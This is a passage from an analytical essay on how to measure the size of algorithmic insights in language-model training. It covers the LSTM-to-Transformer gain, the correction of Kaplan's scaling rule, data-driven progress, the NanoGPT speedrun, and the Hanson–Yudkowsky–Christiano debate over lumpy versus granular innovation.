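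Gundlach and colleagues use the lower figure in their account of historical progress, and shrink the logarithm of every component's gain by the same factor. The gain from rotary position encoding then falls from 1.44 to about 1.09, and the gain from normalizing before each block instead of after it falls from 1.87 to about 1.15.

Logarithms matter for the large changes as well. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352 to the total gain of 3,360 at 2023 compute, or 72% in logarithms. This log share doesn't depend on the order of the changes as long as each factor stays the same, but the share of compute saved does. Suppose the old methods need 3,360 units of compute. If the Transformer comes first, it cuts this to fewer than 10 units and provides 99.7% of all the savings. If it comes last, the other changes have already cut the requirement to about 350 units, and the Transformer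 provides only 10%.

Even log shares depend on where one insight stops and the next begins. Switching to the Transformer gives a gain of 352 times if the model is scaled by Kaplan's rule. If compute had been split optimally between model size and data from the start, the same switch would have given a gain of about 1,300 times, or 88% of the total in logarithms, and the 2022 correction to Kaplan's rule would have added nothing.

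### Loss, test scores and runs that were impossible before

The comparisons so far express differences in loss as compute, but the fits look quite different when the unit is loss. The Transformer's loss is 0.56 lower than the LSTM's at $10^{16}$ FLOP and 0.55 lower at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. This advantage hardly changes over six orders of magnitude of compute, while the compute-equivalent gain, with the LSTM's budget fixed, rises from 7 to 365. Both descriptions are correct, because the same drop in loss takes much more compute at the large scale, where loss is closer to the irreducible level.

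Pretraining loss barely reflects some important changes in AI, though there is a good case for using it as the yardstick. Pachocki argues that most techniques for building AI products harness intelligence that already comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so progress in this prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI. But OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss despite capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, an insight that has almost no size when measured by pretraining loss. Loss and capability can even rank models in opposite orders. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article by Kaplan of Anthropic, gives GPT-4.5 a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137.

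Better training data counts for much more when progress is measured by test scores instead of loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They couldn't fairly compare loss on one fixed text, because the models had learned from different texts, so they used ten relatively easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. Better data was worth 12.0 times the compute, and better recipes 3.7 times. Byrnes argues, in the discussion under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that better training data only slightly improves loss on a fixed body of text. If so, the largest source of gains in the test-score study adds very little in studies that measure loss.

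Gains can also be measured by the cost of training. Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open-source project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold reduction. He roughly guesses that this combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from engineering that makes fuller use of the chips, and only 5 from better learning algorithms.

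The size of a gain also depends on whose compute is counted. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of its training compute. That is a more than 30-fold gain for someone who already has the larger model, but someone who has to train both uses 3% more compute than they would to train the larger model alone.

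Some changes matter mainly because they make a run practical. FlashAttention rearranges a Transformer's calculations so that chips spend less time moving data. It made training three times as fast in some setups, but it doesn't change the number of operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1. Methods for spreading one model across many chips also have a gain of 1, though developers couldn't train the largest models without them. Gundlach and colleagues list both among the innovations that a FLOP-based measure leaves out.

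A method can even look harmful by the standard measure and still be useful. According to Byrnes, the original Transformer needs so much memory for long texts that beyond a certain length the chips do almost no useful work. A 2019 variant called multi-query attention reduced the memory enough to make long texts practical, but did somewhat worse than the original on texts of the same length. Its compute-equivalent gain is therefore below 1 at a fixed length, and is undefined for documents that the original design couldn't handle.

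### A frozen field, an early Transformer and a corrected rule

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses a thought experiment to separate the size of an insight from the rate of discovery. In it, researchers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then make no further algorithmic improvements and only build bigger models until 2025. If the Transformer was $N$ times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and $10N$ times at 2025 scale, anyone who measures progress against the LSTM will find an extra tenfold improvement, or about 39% a year (the post says 50%). Byrnes describes this as milking more and more advantage from a one-time switch. The fitted curves imply an even larger rise. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the Transformer's advantage grows 16-fold over seven years with the LSTM's budget fixed, and 46-fold with the Transformer's budget fixed.

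Byrnes aims the example at Ho and colleagues' estimate of an eight-month halving time. A commenter doubts that their method would wrongly detect progress in the frozen world. A 2025 model there would be no better than a 2018 model with the same compute, so a statistical fit with enough such pairs should show no progress. This is right in principle, though the commenter also notes the familiar problem that date and compute rose together in the real data. Byrnes replies that he isn't accusing anyone of a mistake, only pointing out that the result is easy to misread. The example shows that a growing gain over LSTMs need not come from a stream of new ideas, but it doesn't show how much of the historical estimate came about this way.

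If the Transformer had been invented when compute was scarce, a researcher with a budget of about $10^{13}$ FLOP would have found no advantage, because the fitted curves cross near that point. With $10^{14}$ FLOP, the gain would have been between 2 and 2.6. Both budgets are below the range of the fit, so these figures are only a guide, but at some small scale the Transformer must have looked like a minor variant. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 77 for the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared. They also cite an estimate of 20 to 50 at around $10^{19}$ FLOP.

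Forethought points out that an idea with a gain of 3 today might have a gain of 100 if someone finds it years from now, when training runs are larger. If size means the gain at the moment of discovery, an idea overlooked for a decade will count as a bigger breakthrough than if it had been found at once, even though the delay adds nothing to the idea.

The correction of Kaplan's rule introduced no new component, and developers could adopt it by changing model size and the amount of data. Someone judging by novelty would call it a small refinement, but by the original loss equation its gain reaches about 18 at $10^{24}$ FLOP, more than all the tested changes inside the Transformer combined. The size of the gain also depends on how wrong the earlier rule was. If Kaplan and colleagues had got the rule right in 2020, the same knowledge would have been ordinary good practice, and nobody would list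 it as an improvement.

### What counts as one insight

The Transformer combines several ideas under one name. Researchers had already added attention, the mechanism that connects words directly, to recurrent networks before 2017. The Transformer dropped the recurrence and combined attention with several other known parts. The gain of 352 is for the whole combination, and the experiments on LSTMs and Transformers don't separate the effects of attention, the removal of recurrence and having many layers. "Mixture of experts", by contrast, refers to multiple designs, including some with gains of about 2 and about 7 at the same budget.

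Sometimes there is no sensible way to divide the credit. Another commenter on Byrnes's post points out that many of the practice problems developers now use for reinforcement learning would be useless without the method, and that the method needs problems to train models on. Without either one, the whole gain disappears. Crediting each with the whole gain would count it twice, and any way of splitting it between them is a convention.

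A workable rule is to count as one insight whatever researchers could have adopted or rejected as a unit, and to state what they would have used instead. By this rule, the Transformer is one insight relative to a well-built LSTM, and rotary encoding is one insight relative to a Transformer with sinusoidal encoding. The rule won't settle every case, but it makes the comparison explicit.

### Four definitions of size

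Once the insight and its alternative are clear, there are still several things that "size" could mean:

| Definition | LSTM to Transformer | Correction of Kaplan's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at discovery | about 77 | about 4 for Gopher's actual size and data |
| Gain at 2023 compute | 352 | 3.7 |
| Change in exponent | 0.067 to 0.093 | no fixed change |
| Gain function | $(C/9 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}$ | $M(C)$ |

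(The exponents and the gain function for the Transformer refer to the modern version, with the LSTM's compute as $C$.)

The gain at discovery is the right figure for explaining why people adopted an idea or what advantage its inventors had at the time. It is a poor guide to the idea's importance, because it depends on the date of discovery and on how large a test the inventors could run.

The gain at the frontier of compute is the right one for accounts of past progress, because it measures how much more compute the models of a given year would have needed without the idea. But it goes out of date with every larger run, and for old ideas it eventually becomes untestable. For today's largest pretraining runs, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the rounded fits give the Transformer a gain of over 200,000, and testing that would require an LSTM trained on about $10^{32}$ FLOP.

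The change in exponent doesn't depend on the date or the budget, and a developer can use it to predict how quickly the gain will grow. But the change alone doesn't show whether the idea is useful yet, because that depends on where the curves cross, and it is zero for an idea that halves the compute needed at every scale. Some gains also have no single exponent. The gain from correcting Kaplan's rule, for example, grows roughly as compute to the power 0.31 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and to the power 0.40 at $10^{24}$ FLOP.

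The whole gain function contains all the other definitions, for a stated reference algorithm and measure of performance. It is the most informative answer and the hardest to measure, but it still can't always rank two ideas. For example, one idea might have a constant gain of 3 and another a gain of $(C/10^{18})^{0.1}$, both relative to the same older algorithm. The first is better up to about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and the second is better beyond that, so which is the bigger insight depends on how much compute the person asking has.

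## How much measured progress a few scale-dependent ideas explain

When budgets are rising, an old idea whose gain grows with compute can look like a stream of new ones. In *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which announces their paper, Gundlach and colleagues say that scale-dependent innovations make up most of the efficiency gains in pretraining over the last decade, and that apparent progress in algorithms may owe more to growing compute than to many incremental inventions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further, treating it as conclusively shown that past progress was largely biased toward large scales.

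At small scale, the Modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Multiplying this by published estimates of about 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for tokenizers gives a total gain of about 76. Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000, 290 times as much. If gains were the same at every scale, unlisted improvements would have to supply the remaining factor of 290. If gains grow with scale, most of the gap closes. At 2023 budgets, the listed improvements multiply to 3,360, of which the switch to Transformers and the correction of Kaplan's rule contribute 1,309.

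### The missing factor of 6.5

The reconstructed total of 3,360 falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. On a log scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the 3,360 but only 72% of the 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the gap could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations they didn't include, or an error in the scaling exponents.

Gundlach and colleagues left data and tokenizers out of the 3,360. Including them, at factors of 3 and 1.68, would leave only a factor of 1.3 of the 22,000 unexplained, but both figures are probably too high for this purpose. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the tokenizer figure comes from comparing good practice with a tokenizer built on English text and then used on many languages, a mistake few developers would make. The data figure comes from studies that scored models on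 tests, whereas the 22,000 refers to loss.

An error in the exponents could also account for the whole gap, so the gap is not a reliable measure of undiscovered or forgotten ideas. At the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the known improvements total 485, which leaves a factor of 45 missing, and the two large changes explain only about half of the 22,000. At the high end, the known improvements total 35,860, which is more than the progress they are supposed to explain. The gap was only 3.2 in the first version of the paper and doubled when the estimates changed.

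The match also depends on choosing a large budget for the comparison. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 155-fold for models trained with $10^{18}$ FLOP, which would leave a 140-fold gap. Ho and colleagues' dataset spans more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, and their preferred equation assumes the same rate of progress at every scale. It isn't obvious that this single rate should match the gain at the top of the range. Someone could test this by generating artificial models from the fitted LSTM and Transformer curves, giving them the dates and budgets of the real models, and running the same regression on them. If the regression gave a total gain near 22,000-fold, the scale-dependent explanation would be much stronger.

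The annual rates in the two papers are harder to compare than the totals because they cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues spread their 3,360-fold gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, which gives 2.1-fold a year, and compare that with Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold. But the 22,000-fold gain covers only the nine years from 2014. Over those nine years, a 3,360-fold gain is about 2.5-fold a year.

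### Whether 22,000 is a sound target

Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation. Over nine years, the slow end of their 95% interval for the halving time gives a total gain of about 190, and the fast end gives about 17 million. A reconstruction of 3,360 falls well within that range, but so would 300 or a million, so the agreement between the two papers is weak evidence for either.

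The same statistical study attributes much less of the progress to the Transformer. Ho and colleagues estimate its gain at 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. On a log scale, 7.2 is about 20% of the total gain of 22,000. They also calculate that correcting Kaplan's rule saves a factor of 2 to 4 in compute at the scale of frontier models. Together the two changes would explain roughly 27% to 34% of the total, less than half the share that Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply. However, Ho and colleagues' equation barely lets the Transformer's gain grow with compute, so any growth would probably have been counted as general progress over time.

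A better test is to measure progress without any Transformers in the data. If other designs improved just as fast, the Transformer couldn't be the main explanation. Ho and colleagues tried this and got a central estimate of 8.8 months for the halving time, almost the same as the 8.4 months for the full dataset. But removing the Transformers took out nearly half the data, and the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, which includes no progress. They also looked for a change in the rate of progress around several cutoff years and found no slowdown after the Transformer arrived. This could happen if new ideas kept coming or if one idea kept producing larger gains as training budgets grew.

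There is a more basic problem with inferring progress from published models. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much to scale up after they see how good their algorithms are. A simplified version of the fitted equation is

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}\,(Y - Y_0)$$

where $D$ is the amount of data and $Y$ the year. The rate of algorithmic progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, the amount of extra data that a year of better methods is worth. The equation gives every developer in the same year the same algorithms. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression credits some of their advantage to the data. It then overestimates $\beta$ and underestimates progress. If better algorithms let a developer get away with less data, the bias goes the other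 way.

Whitfill thinks the estimated rate of progress could plausibly be too low or too high. He ran simulations with the real dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers differ, which he had to assume.

His evidence for the direction of the bias is that experiments put $\beta$ at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. As a first pass, this suggests that they overstated the growth rate ninefold. The actual overstatement must be smaller, because a growth rate nine times lower would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about 3-fold, and the Transformer beat the LSTM by more than that in very small experiments.

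Part of the difference in $\beta$ probably arises because Ho and colleagues mostly left the irreducible loss out of their equations. Total loss responds much less to extra data than reducible loss does, so leaving it out lowers the fitted $\beta$. It also lowers $\beta_{\text{year}}$ in about the same proportion, so the ratio of the two hardly changes. Ho and colleagues also report that adding an irreducible loss made little difference to their halving times. Whitfill's general point still holds, though the factor of nine is probably not reliable.

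Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects newer estimates as well. They come from Scher, from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability:

| Study and method | Estimated gain per year | Reported range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, statistical model | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, statistical model | 3 | 2 to 40 |
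| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct observation | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, compute needed for a given capability | 16 | 2 to 200 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, simple regression | 20 | 7 to 40 |

(Scher's range belongs to his overall guess of 20, not to the median of 16. The range for Ho and colleagues is wider than in their paper because it uses updated data.)

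Except for Ho and colleagues' estimate, these figures include some gains from post-training. They are also based on little data, which can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that monthly gain to a full year gives a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million.

If the higher figures are roughly right, the two old ideas can't explain them. Both models in that comparison are Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs contributes nothing to the difference between them, and their developers knew about the corrected rule for splitting compute. Even relative to LSTMs, an unchanged Transformer gains only about 63% a year in efficiency from larger budgets, which is a fifth of a tenfold annual gain on a log scale.

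Newer ideas could also depend on scale, but these datasets are too sparse to show whether they do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has too few starting models at different levels of compute to analyse scale dependence. The claim about a few scale-dependent ideas therefore covers only progress up to 2023, measured by loss and compared with the methods of the early 2010s.

### Better data as the main cause

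A rate of ten times a year looks suspicious for another reason. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, came almost six years after GPT-2. At that rate, its methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, although the two designs have a lot in common. Most of the improvement may have come from the text the models learned from.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues for this explanation. He compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), which he says has nearly the same architecture and training setup but performs vastly better. He attributes almost all of the difference to larger datasets that match what people test, including huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 may well be better at tasks nobody tests, such as recalling obscure forum posts from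 2008.

According to Millidge, forecasters miss this because nobody releases the models that would reveal it. A model with GPT-4's compute and GPT-3's data would show how much the data mattered, but no developer has a reason to train one. He admits that he offers little detailed evidence. To settle the question, he proposes training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data, using the same compute.

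Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind in 2026 with recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out useful text. Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at a single budget of $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. They also built scaling curves from five budgets between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP, with at least three runs per point, and looked for the best model size each time.

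Patel and Han's gains of 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from recipes mean that, on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the progress came from data. Recipe and data seemed to contribute mostly separately, since adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores across the 49 combinations. But Patel and Han report a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the two separate gains gives 44-fold. Either the two kinds of progress overlap more than the test scores suggest, or noise and curvature in the scores distort the conversion into compute.

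This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because the experiment excludes both of the large changes they identified. The earliest recipe already uses a Transformer, and every combination gets roughly its best split of compute. Patel and Han tested everything else, and there data matters more than recipes, at least on these tests and at this scale.

The balance could be quite different for large models. Patel and Han warn that small models benefit most from careful data selection because they have little capacity to waste on bad text, and data-filtering experiments by Mohri and colleagues support this. Some recipe changes also help only with larger models or longer texts. Both effects would reduce data's lead at the frontier. The quantity of text has the opposite effect. OpenWebText holds only about 9 billion tokens, so training a large model on it would take hundreds of passes. For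 this reason, Patel and Han expect the Pile, a bigger and more varied dataset that did much worse than OpenWebText in their tests, to overtake it eventually. The gain from a better dataset's cleaner text can therefore shrink with scale while the gain from its larger size grows.

Other estimates of the gain from data are smaller. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other, though the makers of the newest dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Gundlach separately analyzed Andrej Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2, which matched the originals on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. He estimates that the smallest model needed about a tenth as many tokens as the original, and the largest about a third. Some of that saving came from using data better, since OpenAI had probably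 trained GPT-2 on the same text ten times or more. Gundlach estimates that text quality alone accounts for a factor of 2 to 4.

Better data is a strong rival explanation for progress on tests, but a weaker one for the 22,000 figure. Ho and colleagues found that most algorithmic progress came from using data more efficiently. They attributed 17% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 to data efficiency and 2% to parameter efficiency, with larger models and datasets providing the rest. But their method can't distinguish better text from algorithms that learn more from the same text. Datasets full of practice questions also shouldn't much improve a model's predictions of Wikipedia articles. Epoch AI thinks data and scale dependence both matter, but isn't sure that either can account for the numbers.

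### Many small improvements

In the reconstruction, all the changes other than the two large ones combine to a factor of 2.6. If the real factor is much higher, a few ideas explain less of the progress. Byrnes separately estimates improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the corrected split of compute. He allows a factor of 3 for mixture of experts, up to 1.5 for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2 for tricks they left out. These multiply to 9, which he rounds up to "probably less than 10", or about 30% a year.

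He describes this as a quick guess by someone with no experience of training language models, but it is the most useful middle position available. Replacing the 2.6 with 10 would raise the reconstruction to about 13,000 and lower the share of the two large changes from 88% to 76%. Small improvements would then matter more than Gundlach and colleagues suggest, but still much less than the two large ones at 2023 budgets. His estimate runs to early 2026, so some of the tenfold gain came after 2023.

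Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a very different account in a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes at length. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds many "compute multipliers". Small ones of about 1.2 are frequent, medium ones of about 2 are occasional, and very large ones of about 10 are rare. He guesses that their combined effect is now about 4-fold a year. That would take two medium multipliers a year or about eight small ones, and more if their gains overlap.

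Byrnes doesn't believe Amodei's total. Even allowing for slower progress in earlier years, he thinks it implies at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years of work on Transformers, and he can't find anything like that in the public record. Some of the gain could come from better data or from methods for handling long texts. He suspects that much of the rest is engineering counted twice. Suppose a new chip supports less precise, cheaper arithmetic, and staff adapt the training code to use it without much loss of quality. The company might record a 1.3-fold improvement in algorithms, while an outsider would see the same saving as cheaper hardware.

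The gains from this kind of engineering are also limited, because chips can't run faster than their peak speed and numbers can't take up less than one bit. Such engineering can produce a large one-time gain, or keep efficiency steady as clusters grow, but it can't go on multiplying efficiency year after year.

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Amodei's examples concern the price of reaching a given score on coding tasks, so his multipliers can include cheaper computation and perhaps data, which wouldn't show up in an experiment that counts FLOP at a given loss. He also sees unpublished methods, which Byrnes and Gundlach and colleagues can't. His description is good evidence that companies find small improvements all the time, but weaker evidence for the total of 4, which he gives as a guess.

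Many small changes would show little gain in any measure based on FLOP and still be essential. Millidge (2026), in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, argues that architecture research mainly serves to remove obstacles to larger runs. One of his examples is QK norm, which rescales two of the signals a Transformer compares to determine which words to connect. Without it, the comparison scores can grow until training becomes unstable, and the risk increases with model size. QK norm does little for the loss of a small model, so a small-scale ablation would show a gain of about 1. But leaving it out of a large run might make training fail.

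Optimizers and infrastructure can have the same effect. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), many optimizers, including plain SGD with momentum, can't support large-scale training at all, and the systems that spread a run over many chips are now often the hardest part of such training. Patel and Han similarly think the 3.7-fold gain they found from recipes understates what researchers achieved, because much of the work went into making larger amounts of compute usable.

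Extending the Transformer's curve to $10^{22}$ FLOP assumes that training at that size works. In practice it worked because people had also found better normalization, initialization, optimizers and ways of splitting a model across chips. Those changes account for part of the growing gain over the LSTM, even if none of them makes the curve steeper. Gundlach and colleagues' method counts the whole gain as the Transformer's, which weakens the claim that one or two ideas explain most progress.

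### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public data on small improvements comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. They came from 36 contributors and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. On average, each record was only about 5% faster than the one before.

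METR used an AI coding tool to help sort the records by how original each idea was. Records rated shallow or moderate, such as those that tuned a setting or adapted a known method, account for a 21-fold speed-up. Deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of 1.5. One shallow record gave a 30% speed-up by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released library for attention calculations. Ideas imported from existing papers and software account for a 6.7-fold speed-up, ideas adapted from earlier work with significant changes for 3.0-fold, and ideas invented within the competition for 1.6-fold.

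At a fixed small scale, many modest steps can add up to a large gain. But the 31-fold speed-up in 22 months overstates the rate of discovery, because many of the early records only updated an old recipe with ideas published years before. Gundlach spreads the gains over the period since GPT-2 and gets a reduction in FLOP of about 1.6-fold a year. He estimates that changes that saved time without saving operations contributed only about 1.1-fold to the speedrun, though its starting code was already well optimised.

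The figure of 1.6 also provides a check on the reconstruction. For 2019 to 2023, Gundlach's own experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain at this scale, while the average speedrun rate applied over four years gives 6.77-fold. He thinks over-optimising for the benchmark explains part of the difference, but also that his experiments probably missed some innovations. Because 6.77 comes from an average rate, it can't show when the gains came. Still, a missing factor of about 2 from small improvements would be consistent with Byrnes's allowance for tricks that the paper left out.

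It is uncertain whether these gains hold in larger runs. The speedrun's improvements gave similar gains in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly smaller than at 124 million. Some are probably specific to one model size, such as a learning-rate adjustment that would have to change in a bigger model. Others spread widely, such as Muon, which started in the speedrun. METR classes it as a breakthrough, and developers later used it to train large models including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

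The record has other limits as a guide to how progress happens. METR warns that it omits failed attempts. The rules also keep the model's size and training data essentially fixed, so no contributor could have gained from a better dataset or from an idea that helps only at a hundred times the compute. Contributors to a competition like this will find many small improvements whether or not a few large ones account for most progress at the frontier.

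### What the reconstruction leaves out

Gundlach and colleagues' account stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining. Gundlach said in an online discussion that several later developments are important, including Muon, reinforcement learning, methods for long texts, and multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs to store information about earlier words.

Training after the main run may matter as much as anything in the reconstruction. Epoch AI lists 5- to 30-fold gains for typical single techniques applied after pretraining, and about tenfold for early reasoning models. Including one tenfold gain would lower the share of the two large changes from 88% to 69%, and including two would lower it to 56%. These shares are only illustrative, because multiplying gains in test scores by gains in loss isn't strictly legitimate, but they show how much the result depends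 on leaving this stage out.

The two-idea explanation also fits recent progress less well. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. An old idea whose gain grows with compute can't produce an improvement when compute stays the same, so most of the improvement must have come from better data, new methods or more reinforcement learning.

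## What growing gains imply for the dispute over few large or many small insights

Forecasters were arguing over whether innovation is lumpy or granular long before large language models existed. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether a single AI project could improve its own system so quickly that it overtook everyone else. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a few deep insights might separate a weak system from a very powerful one. Hanson thought powerful AI would need many separate improvements, spread over many organisations that copy from each other.

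Yudkowsky set out his side more fully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what return a system gets when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, and argued that human evolution suggests the return is good. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do vastly more.

Hanson argues from innovation in general, where most of the value seems to come from many small improvements. He later pointed out that citations are spread across papers in much the same way in different academic fields. If citations track the size of ideas, large ideas should account for about the same share of progress in AI as in other fields.

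In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would improve steadily during takeoff, the period in which it goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. His main point was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already changing the world. He therefore expected the world economy to double within four years before it ever doubled within one. He thought it unlikely that there was a "secret sauce", a last missing insight that suddenly makes everything work, but he still gave fast takeoff a probability of about 30%.

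In a series of conversations in 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn these views into predictions. Yudkowsky expected general AI to need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on compute. He expected large wins to become rarer as the field grew, because a small group can rarely outdo a large field working on the same problem. Carl Shulman, another participant, added that with thousands of contributors, many ideas average out into a fairly smooth trend.

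### An argument from scale dependence

Growing gains suggest an argument for Yudkowsky's side:

1. Most measured gains in training efficiency come from improvements whose gain grows with compute.
2. There are only a few such improvements.
3. If a few ideas account for most measured gains, innovation is lumpy.

It follows that innovation in AI has been lumpy. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

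The claim about measured gains is reasonably safe for pretraining loss up to 2023. Forethought notes that even with compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP, nearly all of the estimated gain comes from the switch to Transformers. Growing budgets may inflate the share credited to old ideas, but they therefore don't fully explain why progress is concentrated in one change.

### Whether the ideas are few

Christiano objects that ideas which look large from a distance are usually collections of small ones. He described the history of the Transformer as "take the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention", since researchers had already combined LSTMs with attention. Yudkowsky's own example of a big insight was the earlier discovery of how to train deep networks without the signals inside them exploding or dying out. Christiano answered that this also combined several smaller advances, mostly developed in different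 places: better activation functions, better starting weights, normalization, and connections that let a signal skip layers.

Yudkowsky agreed that the history was complicated. He didn't think that adding attention to LSTMs was a big insight, and when Christiano asked about the Transformer, he found it hard to judge. This makes it harder to use the Transformer as the main example of Yudkowsky's view.

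The reply to Christiano is that developers adopted the Transformer as a unit, whatever earlier ideas it drew on, so it is reasonable to count it as one insight.

The first two premises are also in tension. Mixture of experts and the boundary operator probably belong on the list of scale-dependent ideas, and reinforcement learning may too. Each addition raises the share of progress that these ideas explain, but also makes it harder to call them few. If the gains from a large fraction of useful changes turned out to grow slightly with compute, the first premise would be almost certainly true and the second false.

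For the period up to 2023, this isn't yet a serious problem, because the Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the reconstructed total, measured in logarithms. "A few" therefore fairly describes the historical record. But one of the two ideas on the list is the correction of a mistake about how to split a compute budget. Yudkowsky had in mind discoveries about how intelligence works, and this correction hardly counts as one.

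### Whether a large share means a large jump

The argument's weakest step is inferring that progress is lumpy because one insight accounts for a large share of the total gain. If an insight's gain grows with compute, it arrives gradually as developers buy more compute, so one insight can account for most of the total without causing a sudden jump.

The fitted curves for the LSTM and the Transformer, which cross near $10^{13}$ FLOP, give an extreme example. Suppose a field knows about both designs from the start, increases its training budget 4.1-fold a year, and switches to the Transformer exactly where the curves cross. The switch would bring no immediate gain, because the two designs perform equally well there. Afterwards the Transformer's gain over the LSTM would grow by about 73% a year, reaching about 3,600-fold after 15 years. A historian who added up the gains would attribute almost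 all of them to one idea, even though its contribution never grew more than 1.73-fold in a single year.

Yudkowsky anticipated a similar case in the 2021 conversations. He asked whether an idea would count for his side if it worked only slightly better when first demonstrated, but was four or ten times as efficient a couple of years later, with other innovations added. He suspected that Christiano would see those additions as the whole point.

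The best reply is that real fields don't know every design from the start. If researchers find an idea late, well past the budget where the curves cross, they get all the accumulated gain at once. The Transformer seems to have been a case of this. Its estimated gains at 2017 and 2023 budgets, 77 and 352, divide the reconstructed total as follows:

| Source of the gain by 2023 | Factor | Share in logarithms |
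|---|---|---|
| Transformer, at 2017 budgets | 77 | 53% |
| Growth of the Transformer's gain from 2017 to 2023 | 4.6 | 19% |
| Correction of the compute split | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other innovations | 2.6 | 12% |

On these figures, more than half of the progress was already available when the Transformer was introduced, and only about a fifth came from its gain growing afterwards. The objection that growing gains arrive gradually is correct in principle, but it reduces the size of the sudden gain less than it first seems to.

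The 77-fold gain, however, is measured against a plain LSTM. The strongest translation systems in 2017 already used attention, so no laboratory saw its best system improve that much at once. The evidence on how far the Transformer beat those systems is poor. Christiano read the original paper's figures as showing that it needed about 100 times less compute for English-to-German translation and 10 times less for English-to-French, and said that even this surprised him. A commenter who rechecked the figures found that they supported anything from no speed-up to more than 300-fold, depending on which systems were compared.

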